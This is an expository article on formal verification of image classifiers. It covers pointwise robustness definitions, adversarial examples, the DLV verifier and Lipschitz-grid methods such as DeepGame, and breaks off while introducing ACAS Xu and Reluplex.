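# When a neural network classifier is safe at a point: regions, manipulations and pointwise robustness

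## What it means for a classifier to be safe at one input

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a finite set of classes, such as "car", "frog" or "horse" for a photograph. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People who want to use such a network in a car or a hospital would like proof that it behaves properly, and neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to supply it. A proof usually covers only one input, called the point, and a chosen set of inputs around it, called the region. It shows that the network assigns every input in the region the same class as the point. A classifier with this property is safe at the point. Researchers also call the property pointwise robustness or local robustness.

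### Networks, distances and adversarial examples

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each unit in a layer (a neuron) multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. A very common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer has one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

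A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, say the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It has two hidden neurons and one final number, the margin by which class A beats class B:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- margin = 2·h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

The answer is A if the margin is positive and B otherwise. At the point (0.6, 0.4), the activations are 0.2 and 0.5 and the margin is 0.4, so the answer is A. Real networks work the same way but are too large to inspect. Even the small network for handwritten digits in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) has over 60,000 parameters and 21,632 neurons in its first layer.

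A norm measures how near one input is to another. Going from the two-pixel input (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) changes each pixel by 0.1. The L∞ norm takes the largest single change, so the distance is 0.1. The L1 norm adds the sizes of the changes and gives 0.2, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, about 0.14, and L0 counts the changed pixels, giving 2. All inputs within a distance ε of a point form a norm ball. Verifiers, the programs that try to prove safety, use L∞ balls more than any other region.

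Concern about nearby inputs comes from a discovery that Christian Szegedy and colleagues popularized in 2013. They found pairs of images that people could not tell apart but that classifiers put in different classes, as Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) recount in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. If the classifier assigns an input in the region to a different class from the point, that input is an adversarial example, whether or not anyone is attacking the classifier. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, by Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), shows a picture of a green traffic light that a network classifies as red after a change to one pixel.

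### The missing specification

Proving ordinary software correct starts from a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do. A sorting routine is easy to specify: its output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives an example that is harder to specify, a module in a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects.

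Two papers show how hard it is to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition, a person going on foot, and then replaces "pedestrian" with "person" because that is closer to what a car's engineers want. But "person" is no easier to define in pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by parts, as something with legs, a torso, arms and a head, but nobody can define any of those four concepts on a pixel array either. The white paper ends up treating the dataset as part of the specification, so the dataset has to meet the demands engineers make of any specification, such as completeness and correctness.

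Huang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that the standard is human judgement, since an image classifier should assign the classes that a human would. They write this judgement as a function f from images to classes, called the oracle, and treat the network as an approximation to f built from a finite number of examples. We can find the value of f for a picture by showing it to someone, but nobody can write f out. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, observe that specifying the right answers by hand is "no easier than directly programming a solution" to the learning problem. That seems right, because a full formal description of what counts as a picture of a 7 would already be a perfect classifier of 7s, and there would be no reason to train a network.

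Some researchers instead specify how the whole system should behave. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, takes this approach and has no specification for the perception component. Researchers who specify the classifier itself have few properties to choose from. According to *Generate and Verify* (2020), desirable properties of perception systems are generally hard to state formally, and the main exceptions are robustness around a point and invariance under stated transformations.

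So classifier verification mostly relies on a substitute. A person supplies the class of one image, and someone chooses a region around that image in which they believe the class could not change. The verifier then checks that the network's answer does not change in that region either, which requires only the network and the region.

The substitute leaves most inputs uncovered, as Geng and colleagues found on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Verified neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images, because an unseen image is often much further from its nearest training image than an adversarial example is. Geng and colleagues propose a different kind of region, consisting of all inputs that switch a certain set of neurons on and another set off, where the sets come from the training images of one class. These regions could cover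 up to 84% of the test images. However, they depend on the network being verified, and can include images of other classes. At the loosest setting, 967 of the 980 test images of a zero fitted the pattern for zero, but so did 20 images of other digits. Proving that the network classifies every input fitting that pattern as zero would therefore also prove that it misclassifies those 20 images.

### The general definition

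Write η(x) for the region around a point x. The classifier is safe at x if

for every y in η(x), the class it gives y equals the class it gives x.

This is Huang and colleagues' definition, restricted to regions of inputs. They also allow regions of activations in deeper layers, and they define a variant of safety with respect to a set of manipulations, such as scratches or changes of camera angle. The user chooses the region η, which Huang and colleagues assume "incontrovertibly supports the decision", meaning that every input in it has the same true class. The proof does not check this assumption.

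Other formulations divide the same definition into parts. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) separate three things that a user must specify: which changed inputs are admissible, how far they may lie from the point, and what behaviour counts as a failure. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a specification is a pair of conditions, one on inputs and one on outputs. The output condition is nearly always the easier one to state. Most verification work still uses local robustness as its specification, according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

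### From one point to a dataset

Knowing that a classifier is safe at one photograph is little help in choosing between two networks. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) turned the property into statistics in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They call a classifier f (x, ε)-robust if f(y) = f(x) for every y within L∞ distance ε of x. The pointwise robustness ρ(f, x) is the infimum of all ε at which this fails. It is the distance from x to the nearest input that f assigns to another class, also known as the maximum safe radius.

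Given a threshold ε, two numbers summarise ρ over a dataset. The adversarial frequency is the probability that a point drawn from the data has ρ ≤ ε. The adversarial severity is the average of ρ over those points, so a smaller severity is worse. Suppose five test images have ρ equal to 4, 12, 30, 45 and 60, and ε is 20. Two fall below the threshold, so the frequency is 40%, and the severity is the mean of 4 and 12, which is 8.

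Computing ρ exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size. A ReLU network is linear on any piece of input space where the same neurons stay on, so Bastani and colleagues search only the piece that contains the point, and only for the class with the second-highest score. This makes the search a linear program that a standard solver can handle. Any adversarial example it finds is real, but a nearer one may exist outside the piece. The method can therefore overestimate ρ and underestimate the frequency, but not the reverse.

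They set ε to 20 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255. For LeNet, a digit network that gets 99.08% of MNIST test images right, they measured a frequency of 7.15% and a severity of 12.4. The older search method of Szegedy and colleagues gave a frequency of 1.32% on the same network with the same ε. A third method takes one step along the sign of the gradient, which requires much less computation. It found only one adversarial example in 10,000 test images, so someone using it alone would have thought the network almost perfectly robust.

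After two rounds of training on the older method's adversarial examples, LeNet's frequency fell from 1.32% to 0.99% when measured with that method, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the linear program, so the network had mostly learned to resist the older method's search. Two rounds of training on the linear program's examples reduced the frequency measured with the linear program to 5.03%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a larger network with 91.31% test accuracy had a frequency of 61.5%, which is the share of test images with an adversarial example within the threshold. Its severity was 2.82, so those examples were typically about three steps out of 255 from the original images.

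These are failures that a search happened to find. A verifier works from the other side and proves that there are none to find.

### Constant is not the same as correct

The definition of ρ compares the network's answers only with each other, so a test image that the network misclassifies still counts as robust if the network gives the same wrong answer to every nearby image. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite ρ at every point.

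After a change to the input, the classifier's answer can be compared with any of three things, and Diochnos and colleagues sort the literature by which one a paper uses. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses short names for all three. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses different names for the second and third.

| The answer for the changed input must equal | Names | True classes one must know | A classifier that always answers A |
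|---|---|---|---|
| the answer at the point | prediction change | none | passes everywhere |
| the true class of the point | corrupted instance; constant-in-the-ball | the point's | passes where the point is truly A |
| the true class of the changed input | error region; exact-in-the-ball | those of the whole region | passes where the whole region is truly A |

The name "constant-in-the-ball" is slightly misleading, because Gourdeau and colleagues' version also requires the right answer at the centre. Current papers call both versions, with and without this requirement, local robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses the definition in the first row of the table, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the one in the second.

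Constancy and correctness can also differ for less silly classifiers. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer yes to a string of bits exactly when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule has 2 bits on its list, the learned rule has 20, and every string is equally likely. The learned rule almost always answers no, and by their formula an adversary must flip about 10 bits on average to change its answer, so it is very robust by the first definition. But flipping at most 3 bits is always enough to reach a string on which the learned rule is wrong, usually because the true answer has changed to yes while the learned rule still answers no.

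A classifier that makes no mistakes can also fail the first two definitions. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the class depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true class, so a perfect classifier changes its answer too, and it fails the second definition at every point if the region allows one flip. For this reason Gourdeau and colleagues, like Diochnos and colleagues, prefer the third definition.

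The first definition is better, but hardly anyone can use it because it needs labels for the changed inputs, and those labels do not exist. The second needs only the label of the original point, which the dataset already contains. Gourdeau's version, which uses that one label, is the most widely used notion in the literature, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023).

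Diochnos and colleagues also state that all three definitions agree if the classifier is right at the point and the true class stays the same throughout the region. A region that meets the second condition is called label-preserving. Both conditions are needed to conclude from a verifier's proof that the classifier is correct throughout the region. A person can check the first by looking at a single image. The second is harder to check because the region usually contains far too many images for anyone to look through, and norm balls do not satisfy it automatically. Most of the problems with certificates, the proofs that verifiers produce, come from this second condition.

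### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that if a classifier on real-valued inputs gives at least two different answers, it cannot be constant within distance ε of every input, however small ε is. If one input gets answer A and another gets answer B, the answer must change somewhere on the straight line between them. Every ball around a point where it changes, however small, contains inputs with different answers.

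The smallest example is a standard linear classifier with one input. Trained on five numbers, it learned to switch from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. At the nearest training example, 0.7, it is robust for any ε below roughly 0.0054, but at 0.6946 it is not robust for any ε. Much the same problem arises with whole-number pixel values, because moving in single steps from an input in class A to one in class B must change the class at some step. A classifier can then be robust everywhere only if ε is smaller than one step, so that the ball around each point contains only that point.

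Competitions between verifiers sample their points from datasets, and Izza and Marques-Silva argue that any result declaring a network robust on that basis is necessarily incorrect. This goes too far as a verdict on certificates, since the proof at 0.7 remains true whatever happens at 0.6946. The criticism does apply to anyone who reads a high share of certified test images as a property of the whole network. Izza and Marques-Silva argue that the rarity of inputs near the switch would not answer it, because a probability distribution makes an input unlikely without ruling it out, and has to be estimated from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

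Ordinary robustness cannot hold at every input, so *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a weaker property that can. Two inputs within ε of each other must never get two different real classes, though one of them may get no answer. The paper's networks have an extra output for "no answer", which they give whenever the top score does not lead by enough to guarantee robustness. Training aims to keep the unanswered inputs in parts of input space where no real data lie. On MNIST, the paper's network gave correct and certified answers for 63% of test images at an L2 radius of 1.58.

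Leino and colleagues also prove a limit on how large ε can usefully be. If a classifier is robust with radius ε at two points and gives them different labels, the points must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie in both balls and would need both labels. If two classes have examples close together, a classifier that separates them cannot have a large radius at all of them, however it is trained.

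### One network, one point, several verdicts

At (0.6, 0.4) both neurons of the two-pixel network are on, and the margin simplifies to 3·x₁ − x₂ − 1, which is 0.4. If each pixel can change by up to ε, the most harmful change darkens the first pixel by ε and brightens the second by ε, which lowers the margin by 4ε. The margin reaches 0 at ε = 0.1, at the input (0.5, 0.5), where the answer is B. For any smaller ε, the first pixel stays brighter than the second and their sum stays above 0.5, so both neurons stay on and the formula is exact. The maximum safe radius is 0.1 in the L∞ norm and about 0.126 in the L2 norm.

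A verifier might not be able to prove safety all the way up to ε = 0.1. If it bounds each neuron separately, it must allow h₁ and h₂ to fall by 2ε each, so it can guarantee a margin of only 0.4 − 6ε. This proves safety only up to about ε = 0.067. The bound is loose because no single input lowers both neurons that far at once. Such a verifier is sound, meaning that it never proves a false claim, but it is not complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, settles every claim as true or false, including the claim for ε = 0.09. For large networks, time is the obstacle, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* notes that hard cases often remain out of reach of reasonable computing budgets.

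If only the brightness of the picture can change, both pixels move by the same amount t. The difference x₁ − x₂ stays at 0.2, so h₁ does not change, and the margin is 0.4 + 2t as long as h₂ is on. Brightening never changes the answer, and darkening changes it only when it reaches 0.2, at the input (0.4, 0.2). If only the second pixel can change, no value between 0 and 1 produces a B, and the margin never drops below 0.2.

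Whether the network is safe at this point against changes of up to 0.15 depends on the manipulation set Δ, the set of all allowed manipulations. With the same weights and the same point, the network is safe if Δ contains only a brightness change, but unsafe if the pixels can change independently.

None of these radii depends on the oracle. Suppose people would call the picture an A whenever the first pixel is brighter than the second by more than 0.05. Darkening both pixels equally preserves this difference until one of them reaches black, so the network's switch to B at 0.2 is a mistake. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.09, the network provably still answers A. The certificate for that region is valid even though the region contains (0.51, 0.49), which people would call a B.

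## A verifier that explores a region in small steps

The most direct way to prove that a classifier is safe at a point would be to run it on every input in the region, but even small regions contain too many inputs. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and if each pixel can stay as it is or move one grey level up or down, the region contains 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits. In 2017, Huang and colleagues published a verifier called DLV (Deep Learning Verification), which runs the network on a limited selection of inputs, and they worked out when the results hold for all the inputs in between.

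Their theory starts from the general definition of safety and assumes that people would put every input in the region η in the same class. Since η can also be a set of activations in a hidden layer, the assumption extends to those activations. It is hard to say what the assumption means there, because nobody has beliefs about the right class for thousands of activations until someone turns them back into a picture.

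### Manipulations and their boxes

A manipulation δ turns one input into another, or one list of activations into another. Huang and colleagues introduce manipulations to model what can happen to real images, such as bad camera angles, scratches and weather. They represent each manipulation by a box (a hyper-rectangle) with the original input and the changed one at opposite corners. In the two-pixel network from the previous section, darkening the picture (0.6, 0.4) by 0.1 gives (0.5, 0.3). The box for this manipulation contains every input whose first pixel is between 0.5 and 0.6 and whose second pixel is between 0.3 and 0.4.

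A set of manipulations is valid at an input if its boxes surround the input on all sides. A box with the input at one corner covers only one combination of directions, such as increasing the first pixel and decreasing the second. Two pixels have four such combinations and n pixels have 2ⁿ, so a valid set needs at least 2ⁿ manipulations, or 1,024 for ten pixels.

A manipulation is minimal if smaller manipulations cannot split it at an intermediate input whose class differs from the class at either end, though the two ends may differ from each other. With a minimal manipulation, running the network on just the two ends shows whether the class changes anywhere in the box. If the network classifies both ends as "car", it cannot classify any input between them as "frog".

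### Ladders

The search starts at the point and applies manipulations one after another, each to the result of the last, until the next step would leave η. Huang and colleagues call this sequence of inputs a ladder. A set of ladders is complete if its ladders follow every valid manipulation from every input they reach. The ladders in a complete set form a tree with the point at its root. The set is covering if the boxes around the inputs on its ladders leave no gaps in η.

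The total variation of η is the largest number of class changes along any one ladder. If it is 0, every input on every ladder has the same class, and η is called a 0-variation. This gives a second notion of safety. A network is safe at x with respect to the region η and the manipulation set Δ if

η is a 0-variation for a set of ladders that is complete and covering.

Checking this takes only finitely many runs of the network, while general safety concerns every input in η. Two theorems connect the finite check to general safety.

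By Theorem 1, general safety implies safety with respect to any manipulation set. Every ladder lies inside η, so if all of η has one class, no step on a ladder can change the class.

Theorem 2 gives the reverse implication, provided that the manipulations are minimal. Any input y in η lies in the box of some manipulation that starts from an input on a ladder, because the ladders cover η. The other end of that manipulation is also on a ladder, because the set of ladders is complete, so both ends have the same class as x. If y had a different class from both ends, the manipulation would not be minimal, so y must also have the same class as x.

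### Why Δ has no effect on the verdict

If the manipulations are minimal, the two theorems make general safety and safety with respect to manipulations equivalent. For a given η, the choice of minimal manipulations Δ then has no effect on the verdict, though it may greatly affect how long verification takes. The verdict's meaning for real images therefore depends only on η.

This is odd for something that is supposed to model scratches and camera angles. It arises because Huang and colleagues use the word "manipulation" in two senses. In the first, a manipulation is a change that can happen to a picture. Δ then determines which inputs the classifier has to handle, so it matters a great deal, as the brightness changes to the two-pixel picture showed. In the second, a manipulation is a step that the search takes through a region somebody has already chosen.

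The formal definitions mainly serve the search. Suppose a user cares only about brightness and wants Δ to contain two manipulations, one that brightens the two-pixel picture and one that darkens it. Brightening has a box where both pixels are higher, and darkening has one where both are lower. Neither box contains inputs where one pixel is higher and the other lower, so the boxes do not surround the picture and the set is not valid. To make it valid, the user must add manipulations that raise one pixel and lower the other, which are not brightness changes. The original two boxes also include changes other than brightness. The darkening box, for example, contains (0.5, 0.4), where only the first pixel has changed. A user who wants a verdict about brightness therefore has to express this through η.

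### A region with a class change that DLV reported as safe

Theorem 2 depends entirely on minimality, and Huang and colleagues give an example of what happens without it. They trained a network to classify points in the plane as above or below a curve. The network has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each, and it was more than 99% accurate after training on 5,000 points.

For the input (3.59, 1.11), each coordinate may move by up to 1, so η is the square from 2.59 to 4.59 in the first coordinate and from 0.11 to 2.11 in the second. Each manipulation raises a coordinate by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged. The eight combinations that move the point lead to the corners of the square and the midpoints of its sides. The network gave all eight points the same class as the original input, so DLV reported that the network was safe with respect to η and these manipulations.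 But the curve passes through the square between the nine tested points, and the network's classification changes inside η.

The report was correct under the definition with ladders, but the network is unsafe under the general definition. The results differ because a unit step is not minimal here, since it can skip a part of the square that has the other class.

### Refinement through the layers

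To address this, DLV repeats the search with finer steps in the next layer of the network. Huang and colleagues justify this with the common view that later layers of a deep network represent images in a way that makes the classes easier to separate.

The region in the new layer must cover the old region when mapped back to the previous layer. For each old manipulation, there must also be a chain of new ones with the same start and end. Theorem 3 states that, under these conditions, safety with respect to the new manipulations implies safety with respect to the old ones. If no manipulation in the chain changes the class, the start and end have the same class, so the old manipulation doesn't change it either.

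For the input (3.59, 1.11), DLV selected two of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer, numbers 17 and 19, and let their activations vary by 3.6 and 3.52 in each direction. The new steps, when mapped back to the plane, lead to different points from the unit steps, and one of them is on the other side of the curve. DLV then reported the network as unsafe.

To show that a class change in a hidden layer is an adversarial example, someone has to find an input in the original region that produces the altered activations. Those activations might instead come from an input outside the region, or from no input at all. If the search starts in a hidden layer and nobody has chosen a region of images, Huang and colleagues suggest accepting any image that produces the activations and gets a different class.

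Refinement helped in this example, but the finer steps are not necessarily minimal either. Huang and colleagues call it intractable to determine whether a set of manipulations is minimal in a large network. In theory, they can avoid this check because images are discrete. A pixel has only 256 possible values, so refinement must end at steps of a single grey level, with no values in between. They describe an exhaustive search with such steps as impractical.

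DLV does not enforce the conditions of Theorem 3 exactly, because doing so made the steps so small that the computation took unacceptably long. It requires only that a chain of new steps comes within a user-set precision of the end of the old step. This precision was 0.1 for the curve and 1 for the image networks.

### How DLV chooses its own regions

Users can specify regions and manipulations for their own problem, but in the experiments DLV chose them automatically. In the first layer it examines, DLV selects the neurons whose activations are furthest from the average, up to a number that the user sets. The region allows these activations to move up and down and keeps all the others fixed. In the next layer, DLV selects neurons that receive input from those already selected, again giving priority to extreme activations, and enlarges the region until it covers the previous layer's region.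 Z3, a solver for logical formulas about numbers, checks the conditions.

Huang and colleagues chose extreme activations because they think these represent the most explicit knowledge about the image, and that changing them is therefore more likely to change the class. They also tried derivatives, which were less effective. In networks with thousands of neurons per layer, changing about a dozen was often enough to find an adversarial example quickly.

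This is a sensible way to look for adversarial examples, but it does not fit the theory's initial assumption that a person would put every input in the region in the same class. Nobody looks at a picture when DLV builds the region, and the tool selects exactly those activations whose changes are most likely to matter. The assumption may well hold for some regions, but DLV's method provides no evidence that it does, and the altered CIFAR-10 photographs contained changes that people could see.

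DLV also has to take a shortcut when a region is large. If 40 activations can each go up, go down or stay the same, there are 3⁴⁰ combinations, about 12 billion billion. DLV divides the activations into groups of five, which Huang and colleagues call features, and searches one group at a time. Each group has 243 combinations, so the eight groups have 1,944 in total.

The justification is that features are independent, just as the shape of a dog's eyes is independent of the shape of its ears. But even if the features are independent, the network's answer may not depend on each one separately. In the two-pixel network, darkening the first pixel of (0.6, 0.4) by 0.1 leaves a margin of 0.1 in favour of class A, and brightening the second by 0.1 leaves a margin of 0.3. Someone who checked the pixels one at a time would find nothing wrong, but making both changes together reduces the margin to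 0 and changes the answer to B.

### Results on digits, photographs and signs

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on networks for four image collections, including the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet network, VGG16, has over 138 million parameters.

| Images | Layer where the search starts | Most activations DLV could change |
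|---|---|---|
| MNIST | first | 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | first | 500 |
| GTSRB | first | 1,000 |
| ImageNet (VGG16) | second | 20,000 |

In each case a selected activation could go up by 1, go down by 1 or stay the same. For most MNIST images, DLV found a class change by altering at most 100 of the 21,632 activations in the first layer, and for some images at most 30. Finding a class change took up to several minutes on a laptop. When Huang and colleagues allowed only 40 changes, DLV checked some images all the way to the output layer and reported them safe at every layer.

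On CIFAR-10, a search took between a few seconds and 20 minutes. For one photograph, Huang and colleagues raised the limit in stages from 25 activations to 145, and the network's classification changed only at the last stage, to "truck".

For one ImageNet image of a street sign, DLV reported VGG16 unsafe after changing 6,346 activations in the second layer, about 0.2% of the layer. VGG16 then classified the sign as a bird house. For another street sign, DLV reported the network safe for 20,000 changed activations. Huang and colleagues suggest that changing this sign's classification would take more complex manipulations that involve more neurons.

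"Safe" has a narrow meaning in these reports. For the second sign, DLV varied 20,000 activations, about 0.6% of the layer, and held the rest fixed. It changed them in whole steps of 1, with no evidence that these steps were minimal, so the verdict does not cover the values in between. The curve example showed that the class can change between tested points even in a two-dimensional region. The region was also a set of activations, so the verdict does not establish which photographs of the sign the network would classify correctly.

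The search could also be incomplete. DLV has a single-path mode, which follows one route chosen by a heuristic, and a multi-path mode, which samples many routes. Huang and colleagues used the single-path mode for many of the adversarial examples they show for CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet, and the multi-path mode for a set of MNIST examples. The definition of safety with respect to manipulations requires a complete tree of ladders, and one path can replace the whole tree only if the features are independent. An adversarial example that DLV finds is still real, because the tool runs the network on it.

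Later descriptions of the tool can omit these conditions. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that might help to certify aircraft software. Its table of verifiers lists both DLV and Reluplex as sound and complete, with a network of more than 138 million parameters for DLV and about 13,000 for Reluplex. The table omits the condition that DLV is sound for general safety only if the manipulations are minimal. With unit steps, DLV reported safety for a region that contained a class change. A reader of the table could therefore wrongly conclude that DLV does the same job as Reluplex on networks 10,000 times as large.

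Huang and colleagues write that verification is exponential in the number of features and that its complexity is prohibitive for larger images.

### How fine a grid has to be

DLV had no practical way to tell whether its steps were small enough. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018), which shares three of DLV's four authors, addresses this problem with a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast a function can change. If the constant is 4, moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.04. Networks made of the usual types of layer have such a constant. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) explicitly connects this work to DLV, explaining that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee that manipulations are minimal.

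Huang's lecture slides, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, present DLV's ladders and the later method as parts of one argument. A region contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier searches a finite selection of them. Because networks are highly non-linear, unsafe inputs may lie in small pockets that the selection misses. The Lipschitz constant determines how dense the selection must be to avoid missing them.

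The two-pixel network is small enough to do this by hand. Its margin has a Lipschitz constant of 4 in the L∞ norm and equals 0.4 at (0.6, 0.4), so a single run of the network at that point is enough to prove safety for every change of less than 0.1 per pixel.

Suppose we also want to cover any darkening of less than 0.15. At (0.5, 0.3), which is 0.1 darker, the margin is 0.2. The margin cannot reach 0 at any point less than 0.05 away, so this second run covers the rest, and the two runs together are enough to check infinitely many pictures.

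Wu and colleagues do the same with a regular grid. Starting from the point, they take all inputs in the region that differ from it by a whole number of steps of size τ in each dimension. Any other input lies in a cell of the grid, and its distance to the nearest corner is at most half the cell's diagonal. For n dimensions, half a diagonal is τ/2 in the L∞ norm, √n·τ/2 in the L2 norm and n·τ/2 in the L1 norm. Let g be the margin at a grid point, measured as the lead of its class over the nearest rival, and let h be the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. The class stays the same within half a diagonal of the grid point if

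h × (half a diagonal) ≤ g.

If every grid point in the region passes this test and has the same class as the original point, the region contains no adversarial examples. The verifier only has to run the network on the grid points.

Wu and colleagues also use the grid to estimate the maximum safe radius. The distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid is an upper bound, since a nearer one may lie between grid points. They prove that the true radius is smaller than this bound by at most half the diagonal of a grid cell if every grid point in the region passes the test.

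If the region contains an adversarial example, some grid point will almost always fail this condition, however small τ is. Between the original point and the adversarial example there must be an input where two classes tie. Some grid point lies within half a diagonal of that input, and it cannot have the margin that the test requires unless the tie is exactly half a diagonal away. In the two-pixel example, a third run at (0.45, 0.25) extends the proof by only 0.025, a fourth by 0.0125, and no number of runs reaches the switch to B at 0.2. The test is therefore suited to proving that a region is safe. When a grid point fails, the error bound for the radius does not follow from the theorem as stated.

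A loose Lipschitz constant is easy to compute but requires a finer grid, and a tight one is hard to estimate. Wu and colleagues choose τ directly and assume that a constant exists, so the guarantee applies only if their τ is small enough. Someone with a Lipschitz constant can at least use a formula to check this, whereas DLV's users had to assume that the steps were minimal.

### The search as a game

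Even a coarse grid has too many points to visit, so Wu and colleagues organise the search as a two-player game. They first divide the image's pixels into groups called features. Player I chooses a feature, and Player II changes one value within it by τ. The players take turns until they reach an adversarial example or leave the region.

Player II always tries to reach the nearest possible adversarial example. If Player I has the same aim, the best result they can achieve together is the maximum safe radius on the grid. If Player I tries to prevent this, the result is feature robustness, which measures how far changes must go when Player I steers them towards the most resistant part of the image.

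Wu and colleagues illustrate a simpler version with a picture of a cat, measuring distance by the number of changed pixels. An adversary who can choose pixels anywhere in the picture needs to change only two to change the class. If the changes must stay within a single feature, it takes three pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. An adversary who can change four pixels will therefore succeed if they can be anywhere, but not if all four must be in the grass.

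Unlike the choice of Δ in DLV, restricting changes to the grass alters which inputs count, so in effect it defines a smaller region. However, the features are only sets of pixels, which Wu and colleagues obtain from the network's sensitivity to each pixel or from standard image-processing methods. Within a feature, Player II can change the pixels in ways that would never occur in real grass.

The paper's tool, DeepGame, computes upper and lower bounds on the safe radius. Random sampling of the game tree finds adversarial examples, each of which gives an upper bound. A systematic search raises the lower bound, using the Lipschitz constant to estimate how far away the nearest misclassification must be. Both bounds improve with time, so a user can stop whenever the bounds are close enough. But the running time is exponential in the number of input dimensions. By the paper's rough estimate, the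 game tree has 1,000²⁰ nodes for small images such as MNIST digits and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet photographs.

Wu and colleagues compared DeepGame with DLV and other tools on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a ten-minute limit and a fast version of the search that gives no guarantees. On MNIST, DeepGame's adversarial examples differed from the originals by an average of 6.11 pixels and took about 4 seconds to find, while DLV's differed by 13.02 pixels and took about 3 minutes. On CIFAR-10, the averages were closer, at 2.86 pixels for DeepGame and 3.52 for DLV. DLV was not designed to change as few pixels as possible, but the comparison is another reason not to treat a DLV search that finds nothing as strong evidence of safety.

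Some of the changes would matter on a road. A network for German traffic signs switched from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" after a change with an L2 distance of 0.88, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Wu notes that only one pixel changed. Wu and colleagues also tested a network that had won a public competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard-camera images, with a score above 90%. They took 500 images that the network did not classify as green and made it classify all of them as green by changing an average of 3.23 pixels per image.

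The lower bounds, which prove safety, are much weaker. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship divided into ten features, DeepGame showed after three iterations that at least one feature had no adversarial example within an L2 distance of 0.48, and that all ten features had one beyond 1.75. The gap was far wider for the safe radius of a whole image. On an MNIST image of a 4, the nearest adversarial example DeepGame found was at an L2 distance of 2.84, but it proved a safe radius of only 0.012.

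On a scale of 256 grey levels, 0.012 is about three levels. The proof therefore covers images in which one pixel differs from the original by up to three grey levels, or in which up to nine pixels differ by one level each. All of these images clearly show a 4. The other images between the two bounds, which include almost every change a person could notice, remained undecided.

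## Aircraft collision advisories and regions in physical units

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has only seven inputs, and a pilot would recognise each of them, whereas a photograph has thousands of pixels that mean little individually. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder measured from the heading of the system's own aircraft (the ownship), the intruder's relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, which means carry on, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

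Engineers first built ACAS Xu as a lookup table of over 2 GB, which is too large for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). They later replaced the table with 45 neural networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time. Together the networks need less than 3 MB. Each network takes the five remaining inputs, has 300 ReLU neurons and outputs a score for each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

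The table also gives engineers a written-out version of the oracle, which they lack for photographs. They can look up the intended advisory and compare it with the network's. The table is an imperfect oracle, though, because the networks sometimes perform better than it does.

### Proof by cases

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used these networks as the test case for a verifier that searches a region for an input that violates a claim. If the region contains one, the verifier returns it, and otherwise the claim holds. The search leaves no gaps, whereas DLV could leave gaps between the points it tested.

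Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once we fix which neurons are on, the network is linear. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can then find a violation or show that there is none.

In the two-pixel network, suppose the first pixel stays at 0.6 and the second can take any value from 0 to 1. The neuron h₂ is on throughout, but h₁ switches off when x₂ reaches 0.6, so there are two cases:

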